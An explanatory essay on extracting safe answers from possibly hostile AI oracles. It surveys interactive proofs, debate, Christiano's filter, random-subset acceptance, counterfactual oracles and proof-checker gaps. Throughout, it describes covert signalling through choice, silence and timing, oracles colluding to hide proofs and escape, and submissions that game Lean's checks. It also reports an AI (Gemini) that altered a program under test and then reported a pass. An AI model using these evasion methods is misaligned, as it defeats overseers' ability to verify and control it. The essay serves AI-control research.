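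The question determines the only answer that can pass the verifier, apart from a small chance of error. But the AI can still choose not to answer. Over ten questions, it can choose among 1,024 patterns of answers and silences, and it could use them to steer people towards a plan of its own. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* treats this as a potentially fatal problem. It suggests running several AIs on questions of different difficulty to detect refusals, or committing in advance to which question will follow each possible response. The first method may fail if people misjudge how hard a question is, and the second if they don't know enough to plan a useful series of questions.

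The AI could also send a signal by how long it takes to answer. The essay's remedy is to set a deadline, release nothing before it, and treat a late answer as a refusal.

One reader objected that people can learn from a single bit that a design exists, but not how to build it. The reply was that people can recover the whole design by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, worded so that only one design fits. A harder obstacle, according to the essay, is that nobody has a mathematical definition of most of the things people would want to ask about AI alignment.

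### How hard the honest prover has to work

The definition of an interactive proof allows the honest prover unlimited computing power. A real oracle has limited computing power, so it couldn't carry out some protocols. In the counting protocol with 100 variables, the obvious way to compute even the first honest message is to add up about $10^{30}$ terms. If the oracle can't compute that message, the protocol is still sound, but the advisee gets no benefit from it. The honest prover's workload therefore limits how much good an aligned oracle can do, but it doesn't affect the protection against an anti-aligned one.

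Arvind and colleagues study how powerful an honest prover has to be. For the graph protocol, the prover only needs to be able to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic. For PSPACE in general, the known protocols need a prover that can solve PSPACE problems. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* points out that this is not much of a limit, and that nobody can say in advance how much extra work an AI that already knows the answer would have to do to prove it.

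In a doubly efficient proof, the honest prover must finish in polynomial time, and the verifier must do much less work than the original computation. In a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, the oracle arranges its computation in layers, each using the results of earlier ones. The verifier's work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the input plus the number of layers. This is multiplied by a factor that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the total number of operations.

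The verifier saves a lot of work if a computation has many operations but few layers, so that most of the operations could run at the same time. If each operation depends on the one before it, there are as many layers as operations, and the verifier saves nothing.

A related group of methods, called arguments, uses cryptography to make checking even faster and is already in wide use. However, arguments are sound only against provers that work in polynomial time, and they assume that no such prover can break the cryptography. Like the Baillie–PSW test for primes, they may therefore give weaker protection against an oracle than against human attackers. The protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum doesn't need the cryptographic assumption, because it is sound even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

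An AI might also learn to produce such proofs. Chen and colleagues describe work by Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) on "self-proving models", which give an answer and then prove it to a verifier. The work relaxes the completeness requirement, so the model can fail to prove some of its correct answers, but it keeps the soundness requirement in full. Training therefore affects how useful the model is but not how far the advisee can rely on a proof that passes.

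### Debates about human judgement

All these protocols need an exact mathematical description of the computation. In the counting example, the verifier caught the lie by computing $f$ at $x=5$, even though only 0 (false) and 1 (true) have a logical meaning. It could do this because it had the formula for $f$. If $f$ were a lawyer's opinion of whether a clause was acceptable, there would be no formula, and the verifier would have no way to evaluate $f$ at 5.

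Complexity theorists say that a result relativizes if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same black box. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize. Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute regards this property as necessary for an interactive proof to be relevant to AI safety, because the black box can represent human judgement. (Complexity theorists would call this black box an oracle too, but here it is the source the advisee trusts. The AI is the prover.)

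*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gets around the problem by using two provers that argue against each other. Suppose a lawyer would score each of a contract's 1,024 clauses from 0 to 10, and the advisee wants to know the total. One AI, the proposer, states a total for the whole contract and for each half. The other, the critic, picks the half whose total it disputes, and the proposer splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds only one clause is left, and the lawyer scores it.

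If the proposer's total is wrong, at least one of the two halves must be wrong, so a critic that knows the true scores can trace the error to a single clause. If the proposer is truthful throughout, the critic can't lead the lawyer to an error, because there isn't one. The lawyer reads one clause instead of 1,024. Without a critic, a lawyer who chose halves at random could have as little as a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the faulty score.

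Irving and colleagues proved that debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, and this result does relativize. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that an honest debater can win using polynomial computation, while the judge needs only a few human judgements.

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes too much about the debaters. Both must have an incentive to argue properly, they must be equally capable, and one must be truthful. Irving and colleagues themselves acknowledge that debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

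Debate needs an honest debater, and an advisee that doesn't know whether its oracles are aligned can't be sure it has one. Two anti-aligned oracles could cooperate, with the critic deliberately disputing correct totals. If each oracle has an independent 50 per cent chance of being aligned, both will be anti-aligned a quarter of the time. If they are copies of the same AI, both will be anti-aligned half the time, and the critic adds no protection.

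Another way to use two provers, which doesn't require either to be honest, is for the verifier to question them separately. They may agree on a story beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions start. Arvind and colleagues explain that one prover answers the questions and the other is used to check that these answers don't depend on what the verifier asked earlier. This lets a polynomial-time verifier confirm statements whose ordinary certificates would be exponentially long. The protection disappears if the two AIs find a way to exchange messages. The honest provers also need enormous computing power to agree on one certificate.

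### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Even an honest and equally capable critic can lose a debate if it knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose the proposer claims that a 200-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two 100-digit primes. The proposer divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. The critic can quickly show by a Miller–Rabin test that the number is composite, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so the critic doesn't know which range to dispute. If it could always choose correctly, it could factor the number by repeating the process. It can only guess at each step, and it will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim.

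The proposer doesn't have to know the factors either. It can produce a misleading argument with little computation, while the critic would need an impractical amount to refute it. In this example, the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test, but the problem is more serious when there is no such shortcut.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover–estimator debate. The critic becomes an estimator, which assigns a probability to each of the proposer's smaller claims instead of choosing one to dispute. The proposer then has to challenge one of these estimates. In the example, the estimator could treat both ranges as equally likely to contain the smaller factor. A proposer that can't locate the factor will find it hard to show that this estimate is wrong.

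An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, provided certain conditions hold. The main one is stability, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on very small changes in the probabilities. This requirement protects the judge from obfuscated arguments but also excludes some correct ones, which makes the method less complete.

### One prover and a human judge

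Chen and colleagues try to remove the second AI. They start from a 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with a single prover can handle every computation that consults a black box. Suppose a computation's result depends on whether 1,024 human judgements contain an odd or even number of yes answers. Changing any one judgement changes the result, so an advisee can't rule out a lie without checking nearly all of them.

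A single prover can succeed if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers are wrong. Schöning uses "robust" in a different sense. In the paper's simplest protocol for this case, the oracle first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the full list of questions and answers, which prevents it from changing the list later. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed result with that list. Finally, the advisee picks random entries from the list, and a person checks the answers.

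If $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent, an oracle has to falsify more than 1 per cent of the answers to change the result. The chance that 300 random checks miss all the false answers is about 5 per cent, and for 1,000 checks it is about 1 in 23,000. These figures are the same whether the full computation uses a hundred thousand human judgements or ten million. Armstrong's random tests of an oracle's record were weak against an oracle that lied rarely, but in a robust computation rare lies don't change the result.

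The paper also has protocols that don't rely on cryptography. They are more complicated when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the oracle might adjust its account of one stage to suit what the advisee checks in another. To prevent this, the oracle must send a checksum for every stage at the start. In the table, $D$ is the number of layers in the computation and $d$ is the number of successive stages of human questions. The figures exclude constant and logarithmic factors and the extra checks for greater confidence.

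| Type of computation | Sound against | Human judgements checked | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions independent of earlier answers | Any prover | $1/\varepsilon$ | $D$ |
| Robust, with questions that depend on earlier answers | Any prover | $d/\varepsilon$ | $dD$ |
| Robust, with questions that depend on earlier answers | Polynomial-time provers | $1/\varepsilon$ | A fixed number |
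| Any, if the trusted source is a low-degree polynomial | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | Slightly more than a fixed number |

The last row requires the trusted source to have the kind of algebraic structure used in the counting example, rather than robustness. If the oracle lies about any of the source's answers, its version is a different polynomial, and checking a single random point will almost certainly reveal the difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the source could be a database such as the web, since any database can be turned into a polynomial of this kind. But someone the advisee trusts would have to compute the polynomial's value at the random point, which for an ordinary database generally means processing every entry. If the source is a person, they can't answer a question about a random point at all.

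Robustness is more realistic for human judgement. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so a result that depends on every answer being right wouldn't mean much. They suggest that many tasks could become robust through repetition, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

This doesn't work for all tasks. One exception resembles the paper's own example of a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If the contract has 1,000 passages and five lawyers judge each one, an oracle can hide a bad passage by falsifying three of the 5,000 judgements. The advisee would need to check more than 3,000 judgements at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one, whereas a single lawyer could review the whole contract with 1,000 judgements. A debate could need only one judgement, but only if the critic is honest and can find the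 bad passage.

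## What the adviser can still choose among correct answers

Even a perfect check guarantees only that an answer is correct. When a question has several correct answers, the oracle still chooses which one the advisee sees, and an anti-aligned oracle will choose the one that does the most damage.

The oracle's freedom to choose depends on the size of the accepted set, which is the set of answers that would pass the check. A bit is a choice between two options, so ten bits have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible outcomes. If 1,024 answers would pass, the oracle's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. In general, its choice from an accepted set $A$ can carry $\log_2 |A|$ bits.

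Long answers can leave the oracle far more choice than this. Suppose a formal proof uses 400 variables, and the oracle can give each one either of two names. The names don't affect the logic, so a proof checker would accept all $2^{400}$ versions. The oracle could use its choice of names to encode a 50-character message, at 8 bits per character.

The number of bits limits how many different things the oracle can bring about, but not how harmful they are. Ten bits may be harmless if the 1,024 answers are different wordings of the same sentence, while one bit could be disastrous if it decides between two correct reactor designs, one of which will explode.

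An aligned oracle can use the same freedom to help, for example by picking the proof that is easiest to follow. If the oracle is aligned, any method that takes away its choice therefore also deprives the advisee of this help.

### Questions with a single answer

Some questions leave the oracle almost nothing to choose. Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) discusses problems that have only one correct answer, where people can wait to read the oracle's output until a program has verified it. For example, an oracle that has to list the prime factors of 8,051 in increasing order can only send 83 and 97 or fail to answer. If a problem has several correct answers, the oracle can influence people by choosing which one to give.

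The post is mainly about keeping the AI from affecting anything except through the filter. Christiano proposes fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program in encrypted form without learning what the program does. The AI and the filter would both run this way, and the people holding the key would decrypt only what the filter let through. The guarantee depends on a mathematical problem being too hard for the AI to solve, and Christiano described the methods known in 2010 as very inefficient.

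### Christiano's one-bit filter

Many useful questions have more than one correct answer. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), written two days later, Christiano tried to get answers to such questions from an oracle that hates humanity without letting it choose which correct answer to give.

He assumes that the oracle cares about its own fate even more than about harming people. Its owner can either destroy it or release it into another world, from which it can't affect ours. A more realistic version is an AI that wants people to press its reward button before they press its punishment button.

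The obvious filter would let through any valid proof of, say, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. But a valid proof could also encode a threat that persuades its readers to give the oracle more power. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI.

Christiano's next filter therefore works like the NP-oracle and reports only whether the oracle supplied a valid proof. It accepts messages for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports when that period ends. The owner releases the oracle if the filter reports a valid proof and destroys it otherwise, even if there was no proof to find.

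The owner can reconstruct a whole proof from a series of such reports. The owner puts each question to a new oracle, first asking for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then uses the remaining questions to find the proof's digits from left to right.

Suppose the shortest proofs of a theorem, written in binary, are 1001, 1010 and 1101. The filter reports no for proofs of length 1, 2 and 3, and yes for length 4. It reports no for a proof starting with 0, so the first digit must be 1. It then reports yes for proofs starting with 10, yes for 100 and no for 1000, which leaves 1001. This is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, so if the threat is in 1101, the owner never sees it.

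Each oracle seems to have good reason to cooperate. It can't fake a yes, because the filter requires a valid proof. If it gives a false no by withholding a proof, the owner destroys the oracle. If every oracle cooperates, none can influence which proof comes out. This still doesn't protect the owner if most correct answers are harmful. In Christiano's example, almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity.

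### A faster version with random constraints

The search takes about two questions per digit, so a trillion-digit proof would need about two trillion. Christiano describes a version that needs only about 80 questions.

1. The owner finds the length of the shortest proof by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. Since a trillion is about $2^{40}$, this takes about 40 questions.
2. The owner adds random constraints, each of which half of all possible proofs satisfy. For example, a constraint might require an even number of 1s in a randomly chosen set of positions. If there are $N$ proofs of the right length, about $N/2^k$ of them satisfy $k$ constraints. With 1,024 proofs, ten constraints leave about one.
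3. The owner again halves the range, this time to find the largest number of constraints that an oracle can satisfy. This takes about another 40 questions.
4. The filter lets one last oracle send out a whole proof that meets all the constraints. This is safe only if there is just one such proof that the oracle could find.

The result is a random proof of the shortest length rather than the alphabetically first. Christiano mentions that, with some extra care, the owner can make the chance that more than one proof survives negligible.

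### Why Christiano withdrew the scheme

As with the NP-oracle, nobody can tell whether a silent oracle has failed to find a proof or is hiding one. In the small example, if the oracle asked for a proof starting with 10 stays silent, the search moves on to proofs starting with 11. The owner then ends up with 1101 and its threat, even if every later oracle cooperates.

The oracles could do even more damage by staying silent in the faster version. If there are $2^{500}$ proofs, they should be able to satisfy about 500 constraints. If they pretend they can't satisfy more than ten, the last oracle can choose from about $2^{490}$ proofs.

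In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Oscar Cunningham suggested asking for a proof that the answer is the shortest possible. Christiano doubted that even a very intelligent AI could supply one. Ruling out every shorter proof might mean checking an astronomical number of candidates.

The scheme therefore works only if no oracle will sacrifice itself for the others. Yudkowsky objected that the oracles could cooperate without contact, because each could work out that the others were in the same position and predict what they would do. Another commenter, jimrandomh, replied that they would have no reason to. Christiano's assumptions make each oracle care first about avoiding punishment, so nothing the others could offer would make up for being destroyed. But jimrandomh thought a real AI was unlikely to fit these assumptions. An AI that took over the world might find some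 way to undo its punishment.

Vladimir Nesov argued that the oracles will coordinate to control the world if doing so has any value to them. He also asked why, if punishment worked so well, the owner couldn't ask for the shortest proof in plain English. Christiano answered that the owner must detect a lie to punish it. His filter makes a false yes impossible, so the owner can deter lying by punishing every no.

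In 2012, Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, pointed Christiano to a puzzle from Dai's post *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. One AI wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. The millionth digit of pi decides which of them controls the universe, and the one in control can make either $10^{10}$ of what it wants or $10^{20}$ of what the other wants. The digit is odd, so the paperclip AI is in control. The staple AI asks it to hand over control, because both would have agreed to such a swap before they knew the digit. The swap would have given each of them an even chance of $10^{20}$ of the things it wanted, instead of an even chance of $10^{10}$.

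Wei Dai pointed out that the oracles might make a similar deal before any of them knew whether it would find a proof. In the small example, five of the eight oracles have no proof, and the owner destroys them even though they cooperated. An oracle that doesn't know whether it will be one of the five might commit to a plan in which some oracles hide their proofs, if a successful escape could benefit those that would otherwise be destroyed.

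People disagree about whether a rational agent would keep such a bargain after learning the facts. Nesov first said that the AI in control should keep everything, but later decided he was confused about the problem. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) suggests that someone writing a program before knowing the digit would probably want it to honour the deal later, even given a proof that it had lost. Christiano worked on a variant of the problem at a 2013 workshop, and *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* reports that the participants found an idea that "seems to work".

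A commenter called cousin_it worried more broadly about an AI that considers every possible world that could contain it. It might conspire with other AIs whose existence it had only inferred, or act just as people were about to switch it off. Another reader objected that such an AI would need unlimited memory and time, and so was a poor guide to what a real superintelligence could do.

Christiano edited his post twice. In the first edit, he admits that nobody knows how to prove that an AI that wants its reward button pressed will try to make that happen. The AI might hold back because it suspects that it is in a simulation, and that someone will press the real button only if the simulated AI shows restraint. In the second edit, he writes "This scheme doesn't work at all" and refers readers to the comments by Wei Dai and cousin_it.

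These objections concern the oracles' goals. The filter still guarantees that a yes comes with a valid proof, and the owner can still use questions that have only one answer. But without a reliable way to stop the oracles from hiding proofs, the owner can't assume that the proof is free of their influence.

### Accepting only a random subset

Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, proposes a method that needs no assumption about what the oracle fears. He supposes that a program can test whether an answer is good enough, and that very few of the answers that pass are dangerous. The advisee then randomly selects a subset of all possible answers and accepts only answers in that subset. If the subset is small enough, it will probably include some adequate answers but no dangerous ones.

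The advisee picks a random hash function, which assigns each possible answer a number from 0 to $m-1$. The advisee accepts an answer only if the answer passes the test and has the number 0, so each answer that passes has a $1/m$ chance of remaining acceptable. Let $S$ be the set of adequate answers and $D$ the set of dangerous answers in $S$. The chance that at least one dangerous answer remains acceptable is at most $|D|/m$. About $|S|/m$ adequate answers remain acceptable, and the chance that none do is less than $m/|S|$.

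Suppose there are $2^{40}$ adequate answers, $2^{10}$ of which are dangerous, and $m = 2^{30}$. About 1,024 adequate answers remain acceptable, which leaves the oracle about 10 bits of choice. The chance that any dangerous answer remains acceptable is at most $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The chance that no adequate answer remains acceptable is less than one in a thousand.

The oracle can know the hash function before it answers. As with the random sorting rule in the public proof about graphs, this doesn't help it cheat, because the oracle can't increase the number of dangerous answers. Choosing a suitable hash function takes a number of coin tosses roughly proportional to the answer's length, whereas tossing a coin for every possible answer of 1,000 binary digits would take $2^{1000}$ tosses.

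If $m$ is about as large as the number of adequate answers, only about one remains, so the oracle has almost no choice and the advisee gets a nearly random adequate answer. Fischer compares this to quantilization, in which a system picks at random from the best options instead of taking the very best.

This protects the advisee from a hostile oracle but also limits what a friendly one can do. In the earlier plant example, a random setting gained 8 on average, while the aligned oracle's choice gained 40 and the anti-aligned oracle's lost 60. Letting the oracle choose is better than a random draw only if

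$$40p - 60(1-p) > 8, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > 0.68.$$

A friendly oracle also has to work harder to find one of the few answers that remain. Fischer expects that a smaller $m$ might be enough with an oracle of limited ability, since a dangerous answer only has to be too hard for that oracle to find.

### How small the subset should be

To choose $m$, the advisee needs rough estimates of how many answers are adequate and how many are dangerous. Fischer has no definite method but suggests looking at similar problems with known solutions. He expects a wide margin for error, because plans to take over the world are so hard to devise that they must be very rare among adequate answers.

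If the oracle finds nothing, the advisee may be tempted to lower $m$ and ask again. A hostile oracle can exploit this by staying silent until a dangerous answer becomes acceptable. In the example, lowering $m$ from $2^{30}$ to $2^{20}$ raises the maximum risk from one in a million to one in a thousand. At $m = 2^{10}$, the advisee should expect about one dangerous answer to be acceptable. Christiano's faster search has the same weakness, because a hostile oracle can reduce the number of constraints by staying silent.

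Fischer suggests comparing different oracles and retraining or replacing any that turn out to be withholding answers. This might fail if all sufficiently capable oracles adopted the same strategy.

### When ordinary answers are unsafe

Gwern, a writer on AI who commented on *How to safely use an optimizer*, objected that dangerous answers may not be rare. He imagines asking for a plan to cure cancer. Every plan looks harmless, but each involves setting up a database, and none mentions changing its default password. Strangers copy the data, which includes the oracle itself, and soon use the oracle without safeguards. This could happen without anyone planning it, because computer systems are insecure unless someone works hard to secure them.

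If only 1 per cent of the $2^{40}$ adequate answers had such a flaw, about ten of the 1,024 that stayed acceptable would have it, and a hostile oracle could pick one of those. The advisee could raise $m$ until only one answer remained, but that answer would still have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed. If 99 per cent of the adequate answers were flawed, random selection would not help.

Fischer replied that removing deliberate sabotage is still extremely useful, because the advisee then has to guard only against accidents and human attackers. In Gwern's example, keeping the oracle's computer off the internet and running the plan on another machine would prevent the leak. But Fischer agreed that the method suits only goals for which most adequate answers have no dangerous side effects.

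Gwern also argued that a single bit of choice could be enough to do harm. Given two respectable database programs, a hostile oracle could always pick the one that is less secure by default. Another commenter pointed out that an oracle with two acceptable answers can only choose between two complete, randomly selected plans, and can't choose any one feature it likes. If half of all adequate plans use the less secure program, a random plan has a 50 per cent chance of using it, and an oracle choosing between two random plans can raise that to 75 per cent. With 1,024 plans to choose from, it would almost certainly find one that does. Gwern is right that a little freedom matters when flaws are common, but one bit gives the oracle less control than he suggests.

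### Silence and timing

An oracle can always decline to answer. If 1,024 answers are acceptable, the oracle can convey 10 bits by choosing among them, and the option of silence adds almost nothing. If only one answer is acceptable, it can still convey one bit per question by choosing whether to answer. Sending a kilobyte this way would take about 8,000 questions, though steering a research project might take far fewer.

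If the oracle could also choose which second to answer within a ten-minute window, its timing would add about 9 bits per question. Releasing answers at a fixed time removes those bits.

No such rule can stop an oracle from staying silent, because the advisee can't force it to answer. Asking fewer questions limits how much the oracle can signal, but also how much an aligned oracle can help. Replacing every oracle that stays silent would penalize honest oracles that couldn't find an answer.

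### Limiting the list of answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs that don't require anyone to verify an answer before using it. The paper assumes that the oracle tries to get as much reward as possible, that at least one message it could send would persuade or trick people into releasing it, and that escaping would give it the maximum reward.

The low-bandwidth oracle has to pick its answer from a list that people have made in advance and consider safe to read. The list might contain only "yes" and "no", or the names of 32 companies, in which case the answer carries at most 5 bits. To permit more general answers, people could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

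The list makes an answer safe to read, but not necessarily correct. For correctness, Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on rewarding the oracle once the outcome is known. If the question is which company's shares will do best next week, the oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst, and a value in between for any other. This can also work when success is hard to define in advance. To find a promising research project, people could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

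An anti-aligned oracle that cared about harm instead of reward would name the worst of the 32 companies on the list. The list would prevent the oracle from sending a threat, but the oracle could still cause the largest loss possible from choosing one of those companies.

Splitting a long answer between oracles can bring back the danger that the list removed. Suppose people trust any message of 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can verify and reward the first half before the second oracle starts. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Each oracle must also maximize only the reward for its current answer, because otherwise a single oracle could spread such a message over several questions.

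Publishing a share tip can also make it come true, just as forecasting a bank run can cause one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

### Removing the reason to manipulate

The second design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. It is meant to have no reason to manipulate its readers, because it gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

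After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether people see the answer. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with no reward before showing people the answer. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If the reward is $-(F-o)^2$, where $F$ is the true figure and $o$ is the oracle's answer, the oracle does best by giving its expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads the answer.

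Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden, but its error when they were published never fell to zero. An oracle rewarded for accuracy in the published cases could have predicted 10.5 for the same company, and the prediction would have come true.

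The counterfactual oracle does not make such self-fulfilling predictions, so its answers are most useful when publishing them changes little. It also needs questions that an automatic system can score. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. When the system hides an answer, people also mustn't ask a second oracle the question. Otherwise the first oracle might predict that they will read the second oracle's answer, and its own answer would no longer describe a world without an oracle's influence.

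The design removes the motive to manipulate only if the oracle wants the reward. An anti-aligned oracle could ignore the hidden cases and write every answer to manipulate whoever might read it, without losing anything it cared about. Since nobody checks the published answers before people act on them, the design would not protect the advisee from such an oracle.

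## When the check tests the wrong thing

Limiting the oracle's choice among correct answers protects the advisee only if the answers that pass the check are correct. Repeating a check can reduce false acceptances caused by chance, but some checks accept the same bad answers every time. The specification, which states exactly what an answer must satisfy, may omit something the advisee cares about. The program that tests answers against the specification may have a fault. An answer may also contain a flaw that the advisee lacks the resources to detect.

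### A bridge that passes its stress test

Miller and colleagues propose a task in which an anti-aligned oracle tries to hide a flaw in a bridge design. This task shows how a specification can fail. Suppose the simulation loads the bridge with heavy traffic but doesn't include wind, and the oracle suggests removing the braces that stop the deck from twisting. The bridge is now cheaper and still carries the traffic, so the design passes the simulation even though the first storm would destroy the bridge.

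The simulator has worked correctly, and running it again would give the same result. The mistake is in the specification, which covers only traffic.

How much this matters depends on who proposes the designs. Suppose a bridge can fail in 50 ways and the simulation covers 49 of them. If an honest designer is equally likely to make each kind of mistake, the simulation catches 98 per cent of the designer's mistakes. It catches none of the flaws planted by an oracle that has identified the missing kind and uses only that one. Adding a wind test would stop this sabotage, but the oracle could then look for another omission. Even an oracle that isn't trying to do harm might remove the braces if its only goal were the cheapest design that passes.

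A flawed design that passes is also dangerous to people outside the experiment. Miller and colleagues warn that malicious people could use the plans to fool real bridge builders, or a civil engineer could come across mislabelled plans and build from them. They suggest it may sometimes be best to erase what the anti-aligned oracles have learned before anyone sees it.

### Proofs of the wrong theorem

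For software and mathematics, people can write some specifications precisely enough to prove that an answer meets them. In formal verification, they state the requirement as a theorem in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step of the proof. The proof is a certificate that the advisee doesn't have to read, but the advisee does have to understand the theorem.

Suppose the advisee asks for a program that sorts lists, with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The advisee should also have required the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Even then, a program too slow to be useful would pass.

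*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (Dougherty and von Hippel, 2026) describes several ways a valid proof can mislead. One is a definition that accidentally makes the theorem trivial or useless. For example, to verify a Python program, someone might first translate it into the proof assistant's language and prove that the translation behaves like the original. If that proof assumes that the program always finishes, it doesn't help someone worried that the program might run forever.

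The proof may also be about a different program from the one being checked. Dougherty and von Hippel gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported a pass. One defence is to run the original program and its formal model on the same inputs and compare the results, as von Hippel and his co-authors did for a messaging protocol called GossipSub. This is ordinary testing, so it can miss differences that appear only on untested inputs.

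The advisee also has to decide how much of the world to include in the theorem. A proof about the program that controls a nuclear reactor may assume that the computer chip works as its makers describe and that the reactor's temperature changes in a certain way. Including the chip and the reactor in the theorem would remove the need for these assumptions, but it would also make the theorem much longer. Dougherty and von Hippel point out that reviewing it could then be as hard as reviewing the program. Engineers often avoid the problem by proving that the program is safe however the chip or reactor behaves, but many useful properties don't hold under such weak assumptions.

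One commenter on the post uses as little AI help as possible when writing the main theorem statements, so that any errors in them are random and not the result of manipulation. This is a sensible rule for an advisee, since an oracle that wrote the specification could deliberately leave a gap to exploit. But the advisee's own mistakes can still do harm, because a hostile oracle can read the finished specification and search for a bad answer that meets it.

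A machine-checked proof can also differ from its written explanation. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the machine-checked version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the machine-checked version does solve the problem. But anyone who trusted the paper's argument because of the computer check was relying on a check of a different argument.

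Verified software has similar gaps. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) tests lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. That theorem would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover files that the program didn't compress itself, and nobody had proved anything about the part that opens archives. A 156-byte archive that listed its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program by making it request more memory than the computer had.

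### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, the proof assistant behind lean-zip, is also a programming language. People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, programs that search for the steps of an argument. The result is a proof term, which spells out every step. A much smaller program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from Lean's rules. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider this design a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics, because the proof terms can come from an untrusted source. If a tactic makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, just as multiplying the claimed factors exposes a false factorization.

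A hostile submission may be designed to get around the kernel instead of proving the theorem. It might add an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, or redefine a symbol so that a false statement looks like a true one. Dougherty and von Hippel give an example from another proof assistant, ACL2, in which a special tag allows a "proof" that 1 + 1 = 3. Since Lean files can run arbitrary code while Lean processes them, a submission might also interfere with the computer that does the checking.

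The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It then describes four levels of checking.

| Check | What it adds | What the advisee still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double tick in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of the statement | The authors of imported files, and every axiom in use |
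| List of axioms | Reveals extra axioms and unfinished proofs | The authors of imported files |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | That nobody has changed the statement's meaning or tampered with the computer |
| comparator | Processes the submission in isolation and compares its theorem with the advisee's own copy | The kernel, the comparator program, the isolation and the advisee's statement of the theorem |

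*SafeVerify*, a separate tool, also compares a submission with a target file. The advisee writes the theorems and definitions in the target and leaves blanks for the oracle to fill. SafeVerify runs both files through the kernel again and looks for each item from the target in the submission. The item must have the same name, kind (such as theorem or definition) and type, which for a theorem is its statement. A definition complete in the target must also have the same content. The submission may use only Lean's three standard axioms.

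Suppose the target includes a definition of "sorted" and requires a proof that a program's output is sorted. An oracle could keep the theorem's wording but redefine "sorted" to apply to every list. SafeVerify compares the definitions, so it would reject this. But it allows changes to any definition that depends on a blank, so if the advisee leaves one function for the oracle to write, the oracle can also rewrite other functions that use it.

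SafeVerify doesn't protect the computer from code that runs while Lean processes the submission, so its documentation recommends running that step in isolation. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a Lean user mentions newly found tricks that work against SafeVerify but not against comparator.

### When the checker has a fault

Comparator still relies on the kernel, in which people found several faults in 2026. The most serious kind lets someone prove a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a hostile oracle could use one to get any false theorem accepted. A gap in a specification usually allows far fewer bad answers.

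On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating whole numbers. The "disproof" exploited an error in Lean's kernel. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirm that the error could make the kernel accept any theorem, even when the advisee used comparator. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the error, according to a postmortem quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

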